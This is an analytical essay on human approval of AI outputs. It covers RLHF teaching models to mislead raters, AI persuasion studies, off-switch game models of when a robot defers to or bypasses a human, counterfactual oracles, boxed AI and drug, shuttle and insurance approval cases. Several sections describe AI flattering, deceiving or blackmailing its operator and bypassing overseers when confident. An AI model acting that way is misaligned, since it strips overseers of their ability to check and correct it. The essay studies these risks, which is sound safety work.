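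*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who stand by their claim. They argue that people often can't check a long document for every answer, so it is realistic for the scorer not to have the document. That fairly describes many approvers, but it is a weaker defence of hiding most of the passage from the AI, since few people would ask about a document and supply only the first page.

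The original figures are therefore a poor guide to well-run training. But the experiment and the rerun together suggest that the effect of training depends heavily on whether being right is the easiest way for the AI to look right. Rewarding an AI for convincing people may make it more accurate if it has the facts, but if it can't find the right answer, it can still learn to sound as if it had. A forecast of humanity's distant future could easily mislead the approver, because the AI may not know the answer and she has little to check it against.

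### How well AI persuades people

Developers can also deliberately train an AI to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the study Relins and Birks cite, had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with people. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to persuade made them up to 27% more so. Model size and tailoring arguments to the listener mattered less. If this holds for approvers, they may learn more about the danger from what the developer rewarded the AI for than from how powerful the AI is.

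*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion with a quiz, because political opinions are harder to mark right or wrong. As people answered, either an AI (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) or a human who could earn money by succeeding tried to talk them into a right or a wrong answer. The AI succeeded more often than the humans at both. Its arguments for wrong answers lowered people's scores and earnings, so people were not simply agreeing out of politeness.

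The quiz is closer to the approver's position, because she too has something to lose by believing the AI. But neither study tested trained reviewers with time to check what the AI told them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that, in experiments, AI-generated content can be as effective as human writing at changing people's beliefs, while real-world manipulation is documented but not yet widespread. Yudkowsky tried an extreme case informally. In text-only role-plays, he played a confined AI and persuaded some of the people guarding him to let him out, although they had expected to refuse.

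An AI can persuade its approver only if it has a chance to argue. At a routine gate, designers could show the approver the exact action and withhold the AI's justification until she has made a provisional decision. This is much harder with a Last Judge, who would need a great deal of explanation from the AI to understand a forecast.

### The off-switch game

An AI that gains from approval has an obvious reason to influence its approver. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether an AI that wanted only what was best for its approver would let her decide. In their model, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot wants whatever the human wants, but it is unsure what that is, and she can't specify it completely.

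Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A perfect approver allows the action only when it is good, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot does better by waiting because her decision depends on information the robot lacks.

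Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

Deferring to the approver is worth more than ignoring her, which is worth 2, only while her error rate e is below 0.4. If she decides by tossing a coin, e is 0.5 and deferring is worth 1, so the robot would serve her better by ignoring her.

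The more confident the robot is, the more reliable she has to be.

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect approver | Robot defers if she errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

When a bad action does as much harm as a good one does good, the robot defers only if the approver is wrong less often than it would be by acting. Real approvers approve bad actions and veto good ones at different rates. If the approver were like the testers of Claude Code, who let most dangerous commands through, the robot would act without asking whenever it was more than about 82% sure the action was good. If 5% of its actions were bad, it would wait for approval only if a bad action did more than about four times as much harm as a good one did good.

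Hadfield-Menell and colleagues didn't use a constant error rate. Their imperfect human errs mainly when little is at stake. If an action is worth U to her, she allows it with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−U / β)),

where a larger β means a less reliable human. If β is 5, she makes the wrong decision about 12% of the time when the action is worth 10 or −10, but only about twice in a billion decisions when it is worth 100 or −100. An approver like this would almost never let a catastrophe through. But she has to see what is at stake, and the radiologists who missed cancers at work hardly thought that cancer was unimportant. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops this assumption. It covers any pattern of human error and any beliefs the robot might have, and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

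A robot is sometimes right to bypass the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. But a robot that is wrongly confident in its own judgement will also bypass a competent adult.

### What the game assumes

Above all, the game assumes that the robot shares the human's goals. A robot might instead gain 10 whenever its action goes ahead, whether the action is good or bad. Acting at once is then worth 10, and deferring is worth 10 times the chance of approval, so the robot never gains by waiting. If it must wait for approval, its best strategy is to make approval more likely. An AI that has learned to seek approval for its own sake would have a similar reason to influence the approver.

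The robot must also be uncertain about what people want. If it is sure that an action is worth 10, an approver who might say no can only lower the value it expects, even if its estimate is wrong. Developers who want an AI to defer therefore have to keep it from becoming too sure of what people want, which may be difficult as it learns more about them.

Requests don't reduce the payoff in the game, though real approvers have other things to do. If each request lowered the payoff by 1, deferring in the first example would be worth 5 − 10e, and she would have to err less than 30% of the time, instead of 40%, for the robot to defer. The game also has only one decision, so the robot can't tire her with hundreds of requests or earn her trust with small, harmless actions before proposing a harmful one.

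### When the AI and the approver know different things

In the original game, the human knows whether the action is good for her. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when each side knows something the other doesn't. It keeps the assumptions that both want the same thing and that the human is perfectly rational.

In their main example, a user wants an AI to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has code that works on only one of the versions, and only the AI knows which one. All four combinations are equally likely, and doing nothing is worth 0. Running the code has these values:

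| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the user can't tell which code it has. Approving yields −1 on average on version 1.0, so she refuses, but it yields 2 on version 2.0, so she approves. The average result over all four combinations of version and code is 1.

The AI and the user do better if the AI runs the version 1.0 code without asking and asks only about the version 2.0 code. When it asks, she then knows it has the version 2.0 code, and she approves only if her computer runs version 2.0. The average result is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4, or 1.75. So an AI that wants exactly what the user wants should sometimes bypass her, even though she always makes the best decision she can with the information she has.

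The problem disappears if the AI can tell her which code it has. She then approves only when the code and the computer match, the average rises to 2, and the AI can always ask. More generally, Garber and colleagues prove that an AI that can pass on everything it has observed can leave the decision to a rational human. But partial remedies can backfire. In some of their examples, giving the human more information, or letting the two exchange a limited amount, makes the AI consult the human less.

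An approver whose agent asks to run setup.py without showing its contents is like the user who doesn't know which code the AI has. A gate that forces the AI to ask anyway loses some value, 0.75 on average in the file example. That loss may be well worth it if nobody is sure that the AI shares the user's goals.

In this model, an AI that knew everything its Last Judge knew, including her values, could do just as well without consulting her. Her veto would then matter only if the AI's goal was wrong, a case the game leaves out.

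### An oracle that nobody reads

One way to stop an AI from benefiting from its influence on readers is to reward it only for answers that no one reads. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017) worked out such a design, which they call a counterfactual oracle, in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*.

The oracle writes an answer, and then a random device decides whether anyone will see it. Usually people read the answer, and the oracle gets no score. Occasionally, say once in 100 times, the device hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system later compares it with what happened. The oracle's expected score is then

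0.01 × (score if nobody reads the answer) + 0.99 × 0.

Readers cannot change this number, so the oracle does best by giving the answer that would be most accurate if nobody read it.

For example, an ordinary oracle that earns rewards for accurate forecasts might start a panic by predicting that a bank will collapse, and so turn out to be right. A counterfactual oracle gains nothing from the panic, because it is rewarded only for forecasts that no customer has heard. People who read a forecast have to remember that it describes what would happen if nobody had read it. The oracle must also be unable to predict or influence the random device, and the arrangement fails if a technician glances at a hidden answer.

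The design works for events that will happen whether or not anyone reads about them, but not for the forecast meant for the Last Judge. If nobody reads that forecast, she can't give her approval, the AI never starts, and there is no outcome to compare with the prediction. The programmers could score it only by starting the AI without her approval, which her veto is meant to prevent.

A project could instead ask the oracle what a panel of experts would conclude about a plan after studying it for a month. In the one case in 100 when nobody sees the answer, the panel does the study, and its conclusion is used to score the oracle. In the other 99 cases, the approver gets a prediction of the panel's verdict without the month's work. She would then have advice from a system whose score doesn't depend on her decision. But if another AI trained to impress experts wrote the plan, the plan might fool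 the panel, and an accurate oracle would predict the panel's mistake.

### An AI in a sealed room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) describe "boxed myopic artificial intelligence", a design meant to give an AI nothing to gain from events outside a sealed room. A human operator sits in the room with the computer, reads the AI's answers on a screen, and types replies and rewards. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and the AI gets no reward for any remaining steps.

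The AI chooses each output only to increase its reward in the current episode. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, and by the time he leaves, it has already received all the reward for that episode. Even if it could see how to take over the world, doing so would not increase that reward. Cohen and colleagues include the operator to judge tasks such as proposing a research plan, not as a safety check. A second person, the mentor, chooses the outputs in some episodes so that the AI can learn from her, and it turns to her less and less often as it improves.

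Because the computer stores the rewards in its memory, the AI might try to trick the operator into starting a process after he leaves that would change the stored rewards for the episode. To close this loophole, Cohen and colleagues give each world model the AI considers less initial weight the more memory it needs during an episode. Tracking the outside world during the episode should take extra memory, so a strong enough penalty should make the AI settle on a model in which the outside world stands still until the door opens.

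They prove that, as the penalty grows, the probability that the AI eventually settles on a harmless model approaches 1. The proof depends on the assumption about memory, for which they offer only preliminary evidence. On ten standard simulated tasks, successful programs tended to use more memory when the task was larger. The proof also doesn't cover what the AI does before it settles on a model, and the algorithm needs far too much computation to run.

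### Can the boxed AI manipulate its operator?

The AI still has an incentive to influence the operator while he is in the room. Its only objective is the reward he gives, so it gains from anything that makes him give more, including flattery or a false but convincing proof. Cohen and colleagues accept that correctness is rewarded only as far as the operator can recognise it.

Cohen and colleagues reply that deceiving the operator is "not a dangerous failure mode". If the AI has no aims outside the room, people have time to discover the deception and change the set-up. If a plan turns out to be faulty, a team that now understands the problem better can go in to assess a new one. In the next episode, the team can ask for the best argument that the new plan will fail. Cohen and colleagues take blackmail more seriously, because the AI could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator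 gave it a high reward. But it could carry out the threat only through the operator, so he could defeat it by doing nothing after he left.

This reply is good when people can discover and undo mistakes. If the AI recommends a cancer drug that doesn't work, researchers can find out in a trial and ask again. The reply is less convincing when the first mistake is irreversible. The AI might also earn high rewards by persuading the operator of a worldview that he then spreads to others. It would have no reason to seek or avoid that spread. Unintended disasters are presumably much rarer than those a clever AI is trying to cause, so the design could still remove most of the danger.

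A project could require an approver outside the room to read and approve the operator's notes before anyone acts on them. If her verdict never affected the AI's reward, the AI would gain nothing by fooling her. An argument that fooled the operator might still fool her, so she would be most useful if she knew things he didn't.

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) suggests two variants that aim for correct answers instead of merely convincing ones. One puts two AIs in the room to argue against each other. The other drops the operator's rewards and scores the AI on how well he predicts events after talking to it. At the end of an episode, he reads a description of a possible event and enters his estimate of its probability. The AI's score is the logarithm of the probability he gave to the actual outcome. If the event happens,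 the AI scores −0.11 for an estimate of 90%, −0.69 for 50% and −4.6 for 1%.

In this variant, flattering the operator gets the AI no reward unless it also makes him a better forecaster. The AI could still try to make the events themselves more predictable, so Cohen and colleagues have it treat the record of what happens as something its outputs can't affect. They also keep the sealed room, because otherwise the AI would have an incentive to seize power and replace the operator with something better at prediction. This variant could help an approver who has to judge whether a new drug will work. It would help a Last Judge much less, because she also has to decide whether a future is worth having, which no later event will settle.

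## The approver's own incentives

An approver can fully understand an output, recognize every attempt to mislead her, and still give the wrong answer because the right one would harm her own interests too much. Her decision usually affects her differently from the people who live with the result.

Suppose she thinks an output is good with probability p. If she approves it, she gains g if it turns out good and loses b if it turns out harmful. If she refuses it, nothing happens to her. Approving is then worth p × g − (1 − p) × b to her on average, so she does better by saying yes when

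p > b / (g + b).

The same formula gives the best threshold for society. If society gains 100 from a good release and loses 900 from a harmful one, the approver should approve outputs that are more than 90% likely to be good. But if she gets 1 unit of credit for a good release and 99 of blame for a harmful one, she will require more than 99%. If her employer rewards speed, so that she gains 1 from a good release and loses 1 from a harmful one, she will approve anything above 50%.

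| Whose gains and losses | Threshold | Output 95% likely to be good | Output 70% likely to be good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 90% | Yes | No |
| Approver who mostly gets blame | 99% | No | No |
| Approver rewarded for speed | 50% | Yes | Yes |

Society loses 50 on average when the approver refuses the 95% output (0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 900), and 200 when she approves the 70% output. Only the ratio of g to b affects her threshold. If the credit and the blame were both ten times larger, the threshold would stay the same, though she might read more carefully before deciding.

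### Why drug regulators lean towards no

Drug regulators get far more blame for approving a harmful drug than for refusing or delaying a good one, though both errors hurt the public. Henry Miller, a former FDA official, explains in Issues in Science and Technology's *Drug Kingpin* that approving a harmful drug exposes a regulator to attacks from the media, patients' groups and Congress. An opinion column in The Daily Signal points out that patients who die waiting never learn that a drug could have saved them. In 1974 the FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, said he couldn't find a single case in which a congressional committee had investigated a failure to approve a drug.

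*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* quotes Miller's story about a supervisor who agreed with him that the evidence for a drug was compelling but refused to sign the approval. The supervisor was worried about "how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly" if anything went wrong.

Miller is a critic of the agency, and one story can't show how often this happens. A very high threshold may also be right for a drug that healthy people will take for years. False vetoes are also sometimes visible. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, in Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), describes how investors, financial analysts and patients' groups start to press the FDA as the deadline for a decision approaches.

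Pressure of this kind can correct excessive caution. If people always discover when the approver has refused a good output, and she loses c each time, her threshold falls to b / (g + c + b). For the approver with 1 of credit and 99 of blame, a c of 10 lowers the threshold to 99/110, which equals society's 90%. A deadline is a crude substitute, because it penalises every delay, including one that would have exposed a harmful drug. Carpenter found that doubling the penalty for missing a deadline could make the resulting error four times as large or more.

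### The reversed objection before the Challenger launch

Pressure can also push a threshold much too low, sometimes in a single evening. Morton Thiokol made the space shuttle's booster rockets for NASA. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the rockets' sections. On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) for Challenger's launch the next morning. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and hot gas had leaked past a seal on that flight. Thiokol's engineers recommended not launching below 53°F.

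George Hardy, a NASA manager, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's advice not to launch, but that he would not launch against it. Thiokol therefore had something close to a veto. Its managers asked for five minutes to talk in private and took about thirty. According to the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, a senior executive told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers who objected, recalls in an account on the Online Ethics Center's website that four executives then voted to launch and the engineers had no vote. The shuttle broke apart just over a minute after take-off, and all seven people on board died.

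The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position to accommodate a major customer. Opposing the launch would have annoyed NASA whether or not the seals were safe. Lund also said that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but that evening he felt he had to prove that the rocket would fail, and he couldn't. An approver who says yes unless she can prove that an output is harmful has an approval threshold close to zero.

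Jerald Mason, the executive who mentioned the hats, told investigators that NASA's remarks had made little difference to his own thinking. Both he and Lund remembered a calm discussion of engineering facts. This doesn't rule out pressure, since people may not notice it at the time. Lund said it took him several days to realise that the burden of proof had switched.

### Signing off denials in bulk

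The American health insurer Cigna used a computer system called PxDx to compare each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and treatments that the company accepted for it. If they didn't match, the system's output was a refusal to pay, and a company doctor had to sign the denial. A false approval here is a wrongly signed denial, which leaves the patient with a bill that the insurer should have paid.

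In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had signed over 300,000 of these denials in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said that 50 denials took ten seconds. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had handled. It expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

The low appeal rate matters because an approver loses little from mistakes that nobody reports. Suppose a doctor gains 1 from each correct denial and loses 9 from each wrongful denial that is discovered. If all wrongful denials are discovered, she expects to gain from denying only when she is more than 90% sure that the denial is correct. If only one in 20 is discovered, her expected loss from a wrongful denial is 0.45, and that threshold falls to 31%.

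Appeals don't show how many of the denials were wrong, either. A later ProPublica article on a congressional inquiry mentions another group of Cigna denials, about 80% of which were overturned on appeal. If appeals against PxDx denials succeeded at the same rate, they would show that about 4% of all the denials were wrong, but not whether the 95% that nobody appealed were right.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payments, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. Patients sued, partly because their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna replied that its doctors were the ones using the system. The judge rejected this reading of the plans in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying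 in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), writing that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plans' plain language.

The judge has not found that Cigna's doctors did this. At that stage he had to treat most of the patients' allegations as true. He let some of them argue that Cigna had breached its duty to them but dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits. He also accepted Cigna's evidence that PxDx had not handled the claims of three of the six patients. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied breaking the law and denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". In August 2026 the two sides were still gathering evidence, and they proposed to spend until March 2027 arguing over whether the case can also go ahead on behalf of other patients (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026).

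### Frances Kelsey and thalidomide

The best case for trusting one approver comes from the FDA. In September 1960 the American company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women in Europe took for morning sickness. The application went to Frances Kelsey, who had joined the agency a month earlier. She recalled in an FDA oral history that her supervisors had expected a sleeping pill to be easy to review. For more than a year, she refused to approve it. In November 1961 its German maker took it off the market because it was causing stillbirths and severe deformities. According to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), thalidomide harmed more than 2,500 babies in Germany and 17 in the United States, which had about three times as many people as West Germany.

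Merrell didn't need Kelsey's explicit approval to sell thalidomide. If she did nothing for 60 days, the company could start selling it, so she had to act to prevent that. According to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*, she wrote to Merrell on 10 November 1960 that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. She could do this again each time the company sent more evidence that she found inadequate.

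The law protected her by making the company prove that its drug was safe, and the FDA historian John Swann told The World (2013) that the law "did work in this case." In a May 1961 letter quoted by Upworthy Science, she reminded Merrell that the burden of proof lay with the applicant, a rule that Lund lost sight of 25 years later. Because of this rule, she didn't have to foresee the deformities. She first objected because many of the doctors' reports read like testimonials, and later because a medical journal published a letter about patients with painful tingling in their arms and feet.

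A chemist and a pharmacologist reviewed the application alongside Kelsey, and both found problems. The chemist, who could read German, noticed that Merrell had mistranslated some of the original research. Any one of the three could have held the drug back. Merrell complained and threatened to sue, but according to an article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, "a supportive FDA" stood by Kelsey. She could also ask for better evidence, which is easier to defend than a flat refusal. A Last Judge would have much less of this protection.

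Kelsey became famous, and President Kennedy gave her a medal, because other countries had approved thalidomide and everyone could see what she had prevented. If those countries had all refused it too, it might now be a forgotten sleeping pill that cautious officials had kept from patients. A Last Judge who prevents a disaster will have no such comparison to show what would have happened otherwise.

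### Blame without control

Kelsey could stop the drug she would have had to answer for. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by contrast, describes people who have to answer for machines they barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation.

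Elish's examples include the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where part of a reactor core melted in 1979. They thought too much water was flowing through the system and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct display of the cooling water level in the steam generator, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made serious mistakes, but she objects to treating those mistakes as the whole explanation when managers had also cut corners on maintenance and engineers had designed a confusing control room.

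An approver who takes the blame for harmful releases changes the incentives of the people she shields. Suppose an AI company would gain 100 from a good release and lose 900 from a harmful one, so it should release an output only if the chance that it is good is above 90%. If the company can shift two thirds of the loss onto an approver, it loses only 300, and its threshold falls to 75%. It then has a reason to employ an approver even if she never stops a harmful release.

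If an approver gets the same blame for every harmful release, however carefully she read it, she can protect herself only by refusing more often. If her employer also sets a quota that she can't meet without approving nearly everything, she can't protect herself at all, and reading carefully just adds to her hours. Blame improves her work only if she has the time, information and authority to prevent those releases.

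### When the approver gains from a yes

An approver may also get something from a yes that has nothing to do with whether the output is good. If this private benefit is s, she says yes when

p > (b − s) / (g + b).

If the approver feels society's gain of 100 and its loss of 900 as her own, and has no private benefit from approving, her threshold is the correct 90%. A private benefit of 400 lowers it to 50%, and with a benefit of more than 900 she approves everything. Keeping a major customer happy has the same effect, and the hope of a job might too. Kelsey remembered many FDA doctors leaving for drug companies, which wanted the same skills. A reviewer with such plans may hesitate to annoy a future employer, though she may also work harder to impress one.

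A Last Judge could gain far more than a job. If the forecast future includes a cure for her illness or another thousand years of life, she will want it badly. That desire distorts her answer when she would get something that others wouldn't. It does no harm if everyone else would get the same, because her gain is then part of what makes the future good.

An AI could bribe the approver by proposing a future in which she happens to be rich and admired. It wouldn't have to talk to her or promise her anything, because she would see from the forecast what she stood to gain.

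Arbital's explosives go off only if she says no, which also gives her a private reason to say yes. A project that wanted to keep her quiet could instead isolate her comfortably for the rest of her life, whatever she answered. This would be less cruel, and because it would follow either answer, it would not push her towards one.

### Selling the veto

Yudkowsky's judge can veto the AI's output but not change it. She can still try to influence the output by threatening a veto. For example, before she sees the forecast, she might tell the programmers that she will refuse any future in which her country doesn't get a double share. An information barrier that begins when she enters the room would come too late to stop this.

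How much an approver can demand for her approval depends on how easily the project can replace her. If a release is worth 100 to the project and nobody else can approve it, she can ask for almost 100. If the project can replace her at a cost of 5, she can't get much more than 5. But a project that can easily replace a greedy approver can also keep replacing honest ones until it finds somebody who agrees with it. Her threat to withhold approval may also be a bluff. If she wants to live in the future she is threatening to block, the programmers may refuse to pay and expect her to approve the release anyway.

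Outsiders could also bribe the approver. A rival company might pay her to reject an output, and an investor might pay her to approve it. Secret ballots make it hard to sell a vote in an election, because the buyer can't check how any one person voted. When there is only one approver, her vote is the result, so the buyer can easily check it. He still can't tell whether she would have given the same answer for free, which should lower what he is willing to pay.

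*When Consensus Acquits* examines a similar problem in courts that someone has bribed or frightened into agreement. Outsiders can see how the judges voted but not whether they voted freely. The Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court that tried capital cases, dealt with this by treating a unanimous vote to convict as a reason to acquit. The rule makes sense for a large panel, whose honest members will usually disagree about something. It doesn't help with a single judge, because all her verdicts are unanimous, whether or not someone has bribed or frightened her.

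### A good future with a few victims

A Last Judge would find it hardest to refuse a future that is wonderful for her and nearly everyone else but terrible for a few people. In a 2010 LessWrong exchange about whether an AI built to carry out humanity's wishes might torture someone, one commenter argued that a Last Judge "just pushes the problem along a step", because she makes the plan safe only if she can't be mistaken about the outcome and would give up her own and everyone else's benefits to spare one or more people from torture. Another commenter replied that the judge wouldn't have to give up so much, since the programmers could fix the bug and try again.

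Even an entirely selfish judge may veto a future that contains victims if another try is likely to succeed. Suppose she values that future at 90, the same future without the victims at 100, because she would rather not know that they are suffering, and getting neither at 0. She will refuse the first version if the programmers have a better than 90% chance of producing the second. They may well have that chance if she can tell them what is wrong.

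But under an information barrier they learn only that she said no. If that leaves them a 20% chance of success in two more tries, as in the earlier ten-part design example, refusing is worth only 20 to this judge, so she would approve the torture. On the last permitted try, refusing would be worth nothing to her. A barrier and a limit on tries therefore make her give up more to protect a minority.

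A kinder judge would refuse even on the last try if the victims' suffering mattered more to her than the 90 she would lose. Many people say they would do this, but it is easy to promise before seeing the future on offer. Testing candidates on invented forecasts wouldn't help much, because a candidate loses nothing by refusing one and could even win the job by doing so.

### What secrecy changes

An information barrier makes the drug regulator's problem worse. Everyone finds out whether an approved output was harmful, but nobody outside the room sees a refused one, so nobody can blame the approver for stopping something good, and c is zero. An approver who fears blame can therefore avoid it completely by refusing.

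Hiding the judge's name would also reduce the blame she faces for wrongly approving an output. If her conscience were then almost her only personal stake in the decision, a conscientious judge might come closer to society's threshold for approval than a publicly known one would. A lazy judge, however, would lose her last reason to read the forecast. If a briber did find the judge, nobody else would be watching her.

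Secrecy could have helped Thiokol. If the company had been able to refuse without giving NASA its reasons, Hardy would have had no reasoning to attack. But the failure to tell more senior officials about Thiokol's objection also contributed to the disaster. Four of them, including the launch director, told the Commission that they had not known about it. The launch director said that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F limit. An approver may need protection from people who want her to approve, but her doubts still have to reach anyone who could act on them.

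At Cigna, secrecy seems to have helped doctors keep signing denials hastily. ProPublica describes a denial letter that carried a doctor's signature but didn't tell the patient how quickly doctors signed such letters. One of the patients who sued says he learned about PxDx from the news, although the judge noted that an earlier letter had mentioned it.

### Tenure, sealed records and a judge with no stake

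Tenure would help an approver whose employer punishes the wrong things, because she couldn't lose her job over a decision. If 90 of her 99 units of blame come from the risk of dismissal, tenure reduces b to 9 and her threshold to 9 / (1 + 9), or 90%. It would also make refusing safer for someone under pressure to approve. But an employer who can't dismiss her for an honest mistake may also find it hard to dismiss her for not reading the output. And tenure would do little for a Last Judge, whose job ends when she answers. She would need protection afterwards, such as a pension and immunity from lawsuits.

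A sealed record of the approver's decision could restore some of the missing blame for false vetoes, but only if she believes someone will open it. If she thinks the chance of that is one in two, a penalty of 20 for a false veto has the same effect as a guaranteed penalty of 10. The project shouldn't control when the record is opened, since it may prefer to keep it closed. Cigna kept monthly figures on its doctors, but the public learned of them only when reporters obtained them. A record also can't deter the approver from approving an output that causes a catastrophe if nobody would be left to read the record.

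For routine approvals, a project can often find an approver with nothing to gain. When Cigna refused to pay for a Maryland man's $350 blood test, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. A doctor from outside the company then read the patient's records and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. One case proves little, especially as reporters chose it, but the outside doctor had no Cigna scorecard. If insurers could choose which outside reviewers to hire, those reviewers would have a different incentive.

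Every possible approver has a stake in humanity's future. A dying woman without relatives might have the smallest stake, but she may also care less about getting the answer right. In Cederborg's *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, an extrapolated version of a man named Steve approves an AI that wants to hurt Steve, which the real Steve would have had every reason to prevent. It seems better to choose a judge with the same stake as everyone else. The project could approve a large pool of candidates, have the AI complete its forecast, and only then draw one name by lot, so that neither the AI nor a briber would know in advance whom to please.

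Drawing the judge at random would do little to protect a small minority. If a future has one victim in every million people, a judge drawn from the whole population has a one-in-a-million chance of being a victim. The victims would still depend on a stranger to refuse a future that was good for the stranger.

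## One approver compared with other oversight designs

A second judge with her own veto would make it more likely that someone rejects a future that is wonderful for most people but harms a few, but she would also make it more likely that a good future is wrongly rejected. The same trade-off arises whenever a project adds an approver at a routine gate, and it depends on the rule for combining the approvers' answers.

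### Both, either or a majority

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares ways of organising people who sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level. In a polyarchy, approval from any one person is enough. For example, an inventor turned down by one bank can get a loan from another. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy but rejects more good ones.

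The approver in the earlier worked example passes 10% of harmful outputs and 90% of acceptable ones. Suppose a second approver is equally accurate and makes mistakes independently of the first. If both must approve an output, 1% of harmful outputs (0.1 × 0.1) and 81% of acceptable ones (0.9 × 0.9) get through. If either approval is enough, an output is blocked only when both refuse it, so 19% of harmful outputs and 99% of acceptable ones get through.

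In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) also asked how many members a committee should have, and how large a majority it should require, when every extra evaluation has a cost. Three independent approvers who decide by majority make fewer errors of both kinds than one does. The last column of this table again gives the number by which an approval multiplies the odds that an output is harmful.

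| Rule | Harmful outputs approved | Acceptable outputs approved | Effect of approval on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 10% | 90% | × 0.11 |
| Both of two must say yes | 1% | 81% | × 0.012 |
| Either of two may say yes | 19% | 99% | × 0.19 |
| Two of three must say yes | 2.8% | 97.2% | × 0.029 |

The majority rule takes less work than having all three approvers review every output, because the third is needed only when the first two disagree, which happens 18% of the time.

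If 50 of 1,000 outputs are harmful, the majority rule releases 1.4 harmful outputs on average and blocks 27 good ones. Requiring two yeses releases 0.5 harmful outputs and blocks about 180 good ones. The stricter rule is better only if releasing a harmful output does more than 171 times as much damage as blocking a good one. A difference that large is very unlikely for a command that tidies a folder, but quite plausible for a plan that could kill thousands of people.

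### Misses that two people share

Approvers rarely err independently. They may have had the same training, and they usually read the same explanation from the AI, so an argument that fools one will often fool the other. If the second approver misses half of what the first missed, requiring both to approve lets through 5% of harmful outputs instead of 1%. The second approver still halves the number of harmful releases, but the table shows a much larger reduction.

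A project can reduce the overlap by choosing people who know different things. In the thalidomide case, a second doctor who didn't know German would probably have missed the mistranslations that the chemist noticed.

Two approvers may also each try less hard because the other is there. If each passes 30% of harmful outputs instead of 10%, requiring both to approve still lets through 9%, so the project pays two people for about the protection that one careful person would give.

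Two approvers work better if each writes down an answer before they talk, because otherwise the more confident one may pass a mistake on to the other. They can then discuss any disagreement and correct each other's misreadings, as the members of a clinical trial's data monitoring committee can.

Requiring two approvers to agree makes it harder to buy an approval but easier to buy a refusal. Suppose each approver has a 5% chance of accepting a bribe, independently of the other. A company that needs both to approve has a 0.25% chance of finding both corrupt, while a rival that wants the output stopped has nearly a 10% chance of finding at least one who is. Either approver can also withhold approval until they get a favour.

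### Launch keys and bank transfers

The best-known double check is the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. When an American Minuteman missile crew receives a launch order, its two officers compare the order's code with one in a sealed envelope. The envelope is in a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one. Each officer must then turn a launch key, and the keyholes are too far apart for one person to reach both. A crew in another control centre must also turn its two keys.

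These precautions make it very hard for one officer to start a war by malice or mistake, but they don't check whether the order is wise. The president can order a launch without anyone else's approval. The Air Force discharged Major Harold Hering after he asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. Similarly, requiring two people to approve an AI's plan adds little if they only confirm that the plan came through the right channels.

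The Air Force also expects each of the two people to know the task well enough to notice if the other does it wrong. A second approver without that knowledge might still deter a bribe but wouldn't catch many errors.

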